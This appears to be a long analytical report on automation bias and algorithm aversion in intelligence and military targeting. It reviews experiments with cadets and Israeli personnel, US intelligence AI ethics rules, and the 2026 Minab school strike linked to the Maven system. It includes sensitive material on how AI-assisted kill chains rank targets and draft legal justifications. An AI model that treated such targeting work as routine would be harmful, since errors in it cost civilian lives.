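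An analyst who receives hundreds of summaries cannot question them all, but a tool's record can help her decide which ones to examine. However, the tool's average accuracy cannot show whether three particular reports share a source. Being able to challenge the evidence therefore offers more protection against treating such reports as independent than a good record or a trustworthy colleague does.

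### Holding AI to the analytic standards

McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of Directive 203's nine detailed standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analysing alternatives. He proposed an experiment but did not report testing any model.

He illustrates the first set of criteria with the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way along a one-way street and then pulled over. An AI tool should be able to reproduce these facts and cite the report, rather than just call the driving "evasive". If it suggests that the suspect was trying to shake off the team, it should mark this as an interpretation and cite a basis for it. If a later report establishes that someone else was driving,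 the tool should revise its conclusion.

The criterion on alternatives would require the tool to offer other plausible explanations, state their assumptions and explain why they are less convincing. Meeting all these criteria would make the tool's output easier to check, but the summary about the chemical plant could satisfy nearly all of them. It cited its documents, reproduced them accurately and added no loaded language. An agency would also need to require the tool to trace each report to its original source and flag any report whose origin it cannot establish.

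McMahon also proposed amending Directive 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain it. This rule would make clear who is accountable for an assessment. It would be less effective at preventing errors, since people in the experiments on medical images were also supposed to judge for themselves. McMahon acknowledges that analysts may not know when AI has produced the findings they are working from. In those cases, they cannot correct for its influence.

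In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of how to communicate such uncertainty to senior decision-makers. Its researchers concluded that AI could help analysts find patterns in large volumes of data, but could also add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. They assigned responsibility for evaluating the AI's error rates and other technical measures to the organisation that produces the assessment. The study was mainly about what officials thought and needed, whereas the experiments on soldiers who receive target advice measured performance.

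The study found that decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to detect events than in its ability to explain their causes. They were also more willing to accept its findings if a non-AI source supported them. That is sensible when the sources are independent. But suppose the minister hears that AI has concluded the plant is running and that a human informant agrees. She may feel reassured, even though the AI based its conclusion partly on the informant's report.

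### Five sets of ethical challenges

Blanchard and Taddeo reviewed 131 texts and drew their main themes from 87 of them. Because little had been written about AI in intelligence analysis, they also used research on data collection and predictive policing. They identified five sets of challenges.

Blanchard and Taddeo begin their review with intrusion. Some writers argue that AI protects privacy because human analysts see less of the data. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that collecting and storing data can do harm before anyone analyses it, and that agencies may collect more because AI can process more.

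A second set concerns explainability and accountability, since an analyst may struggle to defend a conclusion she cannot explain. Blanchard and Taddeo recommend models that people can interpret, and cite research showing that these often perform as well as opaque ones on structured data. That advice is harder to apply to a language model summarising reports in many languages.

Their example of bias is EMBERS, an American-funded system for predicting events such as civil unrest. It scored the emotional tone of texts from Latin America using a list of words that US college students had rated in the 1990s. "Graduate" and "diploma" were among the highest-rated words. An analyst reading a forecast of unrest would have relied on those students' ratings without knowing it.

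The remaining sets are authoritarianism and political security, and collaboration and classification. The first includes governments using AI to monitor minorities and opponents, and the second concerns the conflict between sharing information and keeping it secret. Blanchard and Taddeo also describe a federal agency whose AI generated leads for investigators. The investigators were short of time, so they followed up their own leads first and rarely used the AI's. Blanchard and Taddeo do not say whose leads were better, so this might have been algorithm aversion or a sensible choice.

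The review explicitly leaves out trust, automation bias and moral responsibility, which its authors treat as problems of how people and machines work together. They say these problems would magnify the challenges the review describes. An agency could therefore address all five sets of challenges and still have analysts who accept wrong summaries without checking them.

### The American ethics framework and its status

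In 2020, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. The principles are meant to guide staff on whether and how to develop and use AI. ODNI also published a longer framework for applying them, which consists largely of questions for those who buy, build or use a system, such as who is accountable for it, how they have tested it and when a person should be involved. ODNI described the framework as a living document and not a checklist.

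Directive 505 strengthened the framework by making adherence to the intelligence community's AI ethics guidance one of the minimum safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. But it also incorporated risk rules from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024. President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The White House said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

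Critics see the replacement as a loss of protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. It is unclear whether ODNI has since revised Directive 505. The directive does not automatically lapse with the Biden memorandum, because its legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order, but its risk rules refer to a document no longer in force.

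The ethics framework has a separate basis in law. The U.S. Code requires the intelligence community's AI policies to be consistent with the ethics principles and framework "or any successor guidance". This requirement makes it hard for ODNI to ignore AI ethics, but leaves it free to rewrite the guidance.

The community's public website still lists the framework, which was titled *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* earlier in 2026 and is now titled *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, so the new title does not imply that the framework's content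 changed.

### Who can ask when the evidence is secret

Secrecy limits who can hold an agency to account. Managers, inspectors and members of legislative intelligence committees may see classified material, but someone harmed by a mistaken assessment normally cannot, and may never learn that the assessment existed.

Under ODNI's Directive 206, agencies remove the sourcing from an assessment before they publish it. A member of the public might read that a plant has "almost certainly" restarted but could not find out whether one source or three supported the claim. Agencies have good reason to withhold these details, which could expose a source such as an engineer, but an outsider would need them to discover a mistake.

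Even readers with security clearance may not know that AI was involved. Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Agencies may omit this notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security, so material without a label may still have involved AI. The requirement also does not cover free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. Agencies can also waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days.

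Analysts can complain about bias or poor standards, first within their agency and then to an ombuds office at ODNI. Officials can also withdraw assessments. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports that, it said, did not meet analytic standards and were not politically independent. The president's intelligence advisory board had selected them from hundreds written over the previous decade, and a review under Ellis reached the same conclusion. Because the president appoints the board, outsiders might ask whether it was correcting political bias or introducing it, and they would need the original evidence to judge.

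Blanchard and Taddeo recommend an independent body that would examine whether each use of AI is justified. Its detailed assessments would stay confidential, but its membership would be public, and it would share accountability with the agencies for misuse. Such a body could also trace the sources of a sample of past intelligence assessments and publish how often analysts had counted one source more than once. It could do this without naming any informant, but it would need access to the agencies' source records. It might still be unable to trace the report about the chemical plant, because intelligence services usually let foreign partners control who sees the material those partners have supplied.

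## Experiments on soldiers' trust in target advice

Researchers can ask people to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, give them wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Intelligence assessments are harder to study this way because an agency may never learn whether they were right. Few researchers had run such experiments with soldiers until recently, but they have now tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and, in a separate study, Israeli military personnel deciding whether to approve air strikes. Neither group deferred to AI as readily as many legal and ethical writers had assumed, though the two studies measured different things.

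### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The West Point study repeated an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run on the general public, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

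In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn scored by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, those with middling scores 25% and those with the highest 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know a little about AI may be impressed by it without knowing where it fails.

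The fall in switching at the upper end is less certain than the rise. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The published coefficients predict a switching rate of about 19% at a score of 0.9 and 16% at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. The people with the most AI background may therefore have switched about as often as those with the least.

A switching rate also can't show who relied on the AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe the people with the lowest scores as averse to AI and those with the highest as relying on it appropriately, although in their model the second group switched even less than the first. Whether people switched at the right times is better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, and the other half replaced a right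 answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections.

Participants followed the human adviser more often when both advisers were described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were described as still in testing.

### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues, including Horowitz, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured automation bias using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

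| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows show the same errors with different denominators. Cadets made a mistake by following the AI in 20 of 516 rounds, and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592. This mistake was possible only when the AI's advice was wrong, which was in about half of the rounds. If exactly half of the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in 258 opportunities (7.8%) and the civilians made 143 in 796 (18.0%).

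The regression gives similar figures because it includes only rounds with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are the better guide to how people respond to bad advice, although the cadets' 8.3% is based on only 20 errors and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

The cadets relied on AI less, but not because they disliked it. They scored slightly higher than the civilians on overall trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), and more of them saw benefits in it. But they were more worried about its dangers and less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. They also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The civilians made almost no distinction between well-tested advisers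 and those still in testing.

### Whether military training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may have helped, since West Point teaches all of them about AI and military decision-making, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. The cadets all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Of the cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a small amount of course credit.

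The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But such knowledge does affect how far people believe an AI. By 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes, so the cadets might have been more cautious even without military training. Comparing them with other American students tested in 2025 would have been fairer.

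The practice scores are a bigger problem. The civilians were right 52% of the time, and guessing between the two possible answers would have made them right half the time. Many of them evidently could not do the task. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to accept the answer of an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of the civilians' errors may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than automation bias.

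The cadets still made fewer errors after the adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill was not the whole explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill very roughly. Someone who guessed every time would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right and looking competent. Adjusting for such a crude score removes only part of any real difference in ability.

### Keeping an answer is not always aversion

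Kahn and colleagues classify the failures to switch in the table's last row as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were as averse as civilians, and that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. They also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

A more basic problem is that the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, although the method was supposed to include only rounds in which it disagreed. Cadets received AI advice in 44% of all rounds. At that rate, they would have received it in about 519 of the easier rounds, almost exactly the 516 that the researchers counted. The civilian figures match in the same way. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms.

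By a rough calculation, the cadets may have kept their answer in about half of the rounds in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right. If the AI was right in 258 of their rounds, they kept their answer in 229 of those, or 89%. If they were also right at first as often as in practice, 77% of the time, they had no reason to switch in about 199 of the 258. They would then have been wrong at first in the other 59 and kept their wrong answer in about 30.

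By the same calculation, the civilians would have been wrong while the AI was right in about 382 rounds, and would have kept their wrong answer in about 304 of these, or 80%. The cadets would then have been much less averse than the civilians, even though the published rates are nearly identical. The true figures could differ, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, but 45% is not a usable estimate of how often soldiers reject good advice.

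The measure of automation bias is also incomplete because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the same assumptions, the cadets were already wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice, and the advice confirmed their mistake. This happened three times as often as the cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice. In war, a false confirmation could be just as dangerous, because a person who was unsure might stop looking for more evidence.

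### The Israeli strike experiments

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech studied the decision to approve a strike. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, they built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments involving 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

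The main comparison was between participants' judgments of intelligence about a target when it came from the AI system and when it came from human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, people might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

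Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found that this gap disappeared when they provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical scholars often assume such bias without testing for it, but he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

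Some of this behaviour could be reasonable. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the target is real, *V* the military value of hitting it if it is, and *C* the harm to civilians, which occurs either way. As a simplification, she should approve the strike only if

*pV* > *C*.

Suppose she thinks human analysts are right 92% of the time and the AI 85%. If the civilian harm is 30% as great as the military value, she should approve on advice from either. If it is 90% as great, she should approve only on advice from the human analysts. A small difference in her trust in the two would then matter only when the expected harm is high, which is where the researchers found the larger gap.

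This explanation holds only if the officer is right about the two advisers. If the AI were as accurate as the analysts, refusing its recommendations could mean missing targets worth attacking, or spending longer on each. The abstract calls the result algorithm aversion, which implies that participants would have done better to accept more of the AI's advice. To establish that, the researchers would need to know which strikes were justified, and even with perfect information about a target, reasonable officers may disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive.

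The West Point cadets, by contrast, followed human and AI advisers at about the same rate. The kind of decision may explain the difference. Soldiers might accept a machine's help in recognising an aircraft but want a recommendation to kill to come from a person, because a person can explain it and share the blame. The two groups also differed in nationality, experience and what they knew about AI in war, so the comparison cannot show why they behaved differently.

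### Whether changing the adviser can reveal over-trust

An experiment that compares an AI adviser with a human one can show which adviser people prefer. Automation bias is harder to detect this way, because people might trust both too much.

In a hypothetical example, three groups of reviewers receive the same 100 recommended targets, of which 80 are real and 20 are mistakes that a reviewer could find by reading the file. One group receives the targets from human analysts. The other two, one careless and one careful, receive them from an AI.

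| | Real targets approved (of 80) | Mistaken targets approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advice | 77 | 18 | 95 |
| AI advice, careless reviewers | 69 | 16 | 85 |
| AI advice, careful reviewers | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Both groups with AI advice approve ten fewer strikes than the group with human advice, so researchers who looked only at total approvals would find the same aversion to AI in both. But the careless reviewers accept 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes, while the careful ones accept only five.

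To tell these groups apart, researchers must include recommendations they know are wrong, put the contrary evidence where participants can find it, and record whether they look at it. They also need to know how people judge the same files without a recommendation, as in the ear study, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a misleading file.

The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay describe how the researchers varied the adviser, the expected civilian harm and the information on the screen, but neither mentions deliberately wrong recommendations. Based on these descriptions, the finding of no automation bias means that participants did not defer to the AI more than to human analysts. They may still have deferred too much to both, as the captain's adviser on the Vincennes did to a colleague's false report.

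The effect of the additional information is also hard to interpret. According to the abstract, it promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes the information as three pieces of source data. If so, participants could check the recommendation against the data, and having something to check against helped people in the maze experiments catch wrong advice. But the gap would also have closed if the information had made every AI recommendation more convincing, including the bad ones, as explanations sometimes do in civilian tasks.

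The difference matters to an army that is choosing an interface. Suppose it adds source data to the screen, and officers then approve the AI's targets as often as those of human analysts. The change may have ended their aversion to the AI, but if some of their earlier refusals were correct, it also removed a safeguard. To find out, the army would have to count how many mistaken targets officers approved before and after the change.

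The West Point study is better suited to detecting commission errors, since the experimenters varied both the adviser and whether the advice was right. But it could not detect omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Participants always saw the aircraft and had to give an answer, so nobody could overlook something, such as a hospital, because the software had not marked it.

### What a survey leaves out

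These results weaken the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But they are poor evidence that soldiers will catch the machine's errors in a real war, because several features of the experiments probably made people more careful than they would be at work.

The cadets identified each aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of their first answer. Deciding first is one of the forcing designs that, as a group, helped people resist wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. A targeting system often picks a building or a person out of a mass of data first, so the officer starts with a proposed target and has no earlier judgment of her own to defend.

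The participants also had no time to become complacent. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. Participants received no feedback on the AI's accuracy, so they never saw the long runs of correct answers that users of a working system see. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such consistency can make users less careful. An officer who is suspicious of the first recommendation she receives might come to treat them as routine after seeing a thousand.

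Careful review is harder when there are many targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of an army whose analysts once found 100 legitimate targets in a year and whose AI now produces 50 a day. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an officer needs more than eight hours to review 50 targets. Spending five more minutes on each would add four hours, which even an officer who is sceptical about AI may not have.

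Scepticism about individual targets also does little to limit the total number of strikes. The AI in this example would propose 50 targets a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers rejected half of them, they would still approve more than 9,000, about 90 times as many as human analysts used to find. Shereshevsky considers this increase a greater danger than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. Armies have never attacked everything that the law allows, partly because they could not find it all, and AI removes much of that limit. He stresses that this argument is theoretical, and that armies might seek as much destruction without AI.

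An individual survey also cannot capture the influence of orders. An officer who approves 50 targets because her commander expects 50 might not trust the system at all. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests several causes for the hurried target reviews that journalists have reported there, including automation bias, pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers having only seconds to review targets from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. If reviews were hurried, the remedy would depend on the cause, since training might reduce automation bias but would not relieve fatigue or the pressure to approve targets.

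Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish the bias of the person at the screen from errors by senior officers, such as standard procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained this way, and a well-calibrated lieutenant from West Point would have been too. The researchers recommend experiments with teams, which could test how a person's judgment changes when someone senior is waiting for an answer.

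More realistic experiments may also show that people sometimes fail to consider AI advice, rather than deferring to it or rejecting it. In simulations published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers observed how participants decided whether to use lethal force, instead of relying only on a questionnaire. They concluded that people using a decision-support system may not always take its data into account. Someone concentrating on a threat might not notice the advice, and a survey that shows only the recommendation on a screen would not reveal this.

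Governments have so far concentrated on over-trust. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training could do harm if it only makes soldiers more suspicious, because they would then reject good advice as well as bad. For example, people could die if soldiers rejected a correct warning that a target is a civilian building. Training needs to teach soldiers when a particular system tends to be wrong. To find out whether the training works, armies need to measure how often soldiers accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

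An army could run such an experiment on its own targeting system during exercises. It could add some mistaken targets to the system's output, put evidence of each mistake in the target's file, and record how many of these targets reviewers approve and whether they open the files. Repeating the test at the start and end of a long shift, with and without a quota for approvals, could separate the effects of trust, fatigue and orders. The army would also have to include correct warnings that a strike would hit civilians, and count how often reviewers ignored them.

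## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Centcom staff were hurrying to prepare a long list of targets with Maven, a system that includes AI. Experiments on soldiers mostly leave out such time pressure, but the experimenter knows what each participant saw and whether the advice was right. The public record on Minab consists largely of what unnamed officials have told reporters.

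### What Maven does

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, trained software to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. The related Maven Smart System is a platform that combines these detections with other intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Google left the project in 2018 after protests and that the data-analysis company Palantir took its place.

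The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's investigation of the strike, reports that the platform draws on more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar readings and intercepted signals. The software classifies possible targets, suggests which to strike and in what order, and recommends a weapon for each. People then review the list before a crew fires. This review has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The military calls the whole sequence the "kill chain". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, says people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

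Accounts differ on how much of this work a language model does. Military Times reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, helps to rank targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. The difference matters because a reviewer can check a summary against the original document but has no original for checking a judgment of importance.

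Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures have little bearing on the Minab strike, because the target was a fixed building that the military had put on file years earlier.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful attack, because detecting a vehicle is not evidence that the people inside are a threat. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

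### How many people died

The published death tolls for Minab differ, and some come from a party to the war.

| Source of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | at least 175 | most |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the figures from state media and Amnesty, and The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) gives the ambassador's figure. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's count and reports that a separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths in total. State media gave 168 as the number of children killed, so someone may have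 confused the two totals. Amnesty and the UN mission are independent of both governments and their counts nearly agree, but that agreement would be weaker evidence if both relied on the same records.

### An old record and its warnings

The school had once been part of the neighbouring Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A Reuters investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and years of online activity.

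Within weeks of the strike, sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that Centcom had produced the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied that intelligence without updating it to show the school. This explains why the military thought the site was a base, but not why nobody corrected the mistake.

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search could have found the school. But parts of their account describe how the military usually works rather than what it did in this case. For example, they said that reviewers would have looked at the target again in the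 24 to 48 hours before the strike and asked for computer analysis of the images if they had noticed anything odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that analysis.

Bloomberg reported that at least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The planners may therefore never have seen the note.

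In July 2026, CNN reported, citing three sources, that messages in the targeting system had marked some intelligence on Iranian targets as years old and in need of checking. According to *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (Sofokleous10, 2026), a Greek account of CNN's report, a senior officer had to approve adding any site with flagged intelligence to the strike list. Two of the sources said that commanders had gone ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last.

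It makes sense to check mobile targets first, because a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move within an hour. But a building's use can change while its location stays the same, and this becomes more likely the longer the building goes unchecked. If 1% of the buildings on a list changed from military to civilian use each year, almost 10% of the entries would be wrong after ten years without a check, even though every coordinate would still be exact.

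The reported age of the image that planners used is also hard to reconcile with what it showed. *Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, describes a New York Times finding that the image was about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date it to around 2019, after the walls and the painted playground had appeared. Either the image was older than reported, and the main failure was in keeping the file current, or it showed the changes, and a person had the contrary evidence on the screen but nobody recognised what it meant.

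### What Bloomberg reported about Maven

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and that Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts but now took a few minutes.

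This is compatible with most of what Albergotti's sources said. People could have created the false record, and Maven could then have recommended a strike based on it. Since the site was already on file, Maven may mainly have affected when the military attacked it. But if commanders could strike only some of their possible targets on the first day, without the recommendation there may have been weeks more in which someone could have corrected the record.

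Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. If so, Palantir and the government could each have thought the other was checking the intelligence for flaws.

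The Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm, partly in response to a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, because of the cuts and because the military had decided not to involve them in planning. These reviews were not required, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the school.

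### What would show automation bias

As with the Patriot shootings, the bad outcome does not prove automation bias. Investigators would need signs that people neglected contrary evidence available to them, and those signs would differ between stages of the kill chain.

The error in the old file was human, since people classified the site and then failed to reclassify it. The planners could be faulted for missing the analyst's 2019 note only if they could have opened it. The school's website was easier to find, at least for staff with access to the public internet. If planners didn't look for it because they thought Maven had already checked, but did run such searches for targets that reached them by other routes, that would be a sign of automation bias.

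Maven's ranking could have misled people even if the system worked correctly. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so a site recorded as one of its facilities would rank high too. That rank would be based on the label, so it wouldn't be evidence that the label was correct. A planner who took it as further confirmation that the site was military would be counting the same source twice. The Pentagon could test for this by giving planners identical files with and without Maven's ranking and recording how thoroughly they checked each one.

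Computer logs of what reviewers opened before they approved the target would be the best evidence about human review. A reviewer who did not open an available current image might have been deferring to Maven or might have had no time. A reviewer who opened it but mistook the playground for a parade ground would have made an error of interpretation. The strongest sign of an omission error is the reported expectation that Maven would flag stale records, but the officials did not say how many staff expected this or whether any of them had handled the Minab file.

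CNN's account suggests the opposite. If a senior officer saw a correct machine warning that the record was out of date and approved the target anyway, that is closer to what happened on the Vincennes than to automation bias. Both accounts could be true if commanders overrode the warnings and staff later in the process used a Maven screen that did not show them. The inquiry could settle this by establishing who saw a warning, on which screen, and whether they could still remove the target.

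The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The military had chosen many of the targets long before, and several people can review different files at once. If ten people had split 1,000 targets and each worked for eight hours, they would have had just under five minutes per target, and 100 people would have had 48 minutes. Preparing the lists also took less time, but staff could have used the hours they saved to check the files more carefully. According to the officials, however, the order for a massive first-day attack reduced the time for finalising targets.

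To show that haste caused the error, investigators would need to know how many people reviewed how many files, and whether the reviewers rejected fewer targets as the deadline approached. Haste and automation bias can also occur together, since someone short of time has more reason to hope the software has done the checking.

Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have caught some anomalies. They could reduce deaths, but they also give staff more reason to expect Maven to do the checking. Suppose reviewers used to catch 50% of outdated records on their own, but now catch only 10% of those the software misses. The software would have to catch more than about 44% of outdated records for the two together to catch more than the reviewers did alone. Palantir's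 count of anomalies isn't enough to tell whether it does, because the count leaves out the records the software missed.

### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. News reports differ on which war crime the mission cited. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a finding of "launching indiscriminate attacks", which are attacks that do not properly distinguish between military and civilian targets, in its account of Minab and a second American strike. EconoTimes instead quotes a finding of "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which means that the attack was aimed at something civilian.

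The mission also found that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That charge is more serious than the account Pentagon officials gave Bloomberg, which described a series of small mistakes. It would be easier to support if CNN is right that commanders went ahead knowing that some of their intelligence was out of date. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it, saying the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

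The Pentagon's inquiry, which began in March, could resolve much of this. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October 2026. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, had asked Hegseth for its status and a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release it. On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, every failure described above could still have occurred.

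### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

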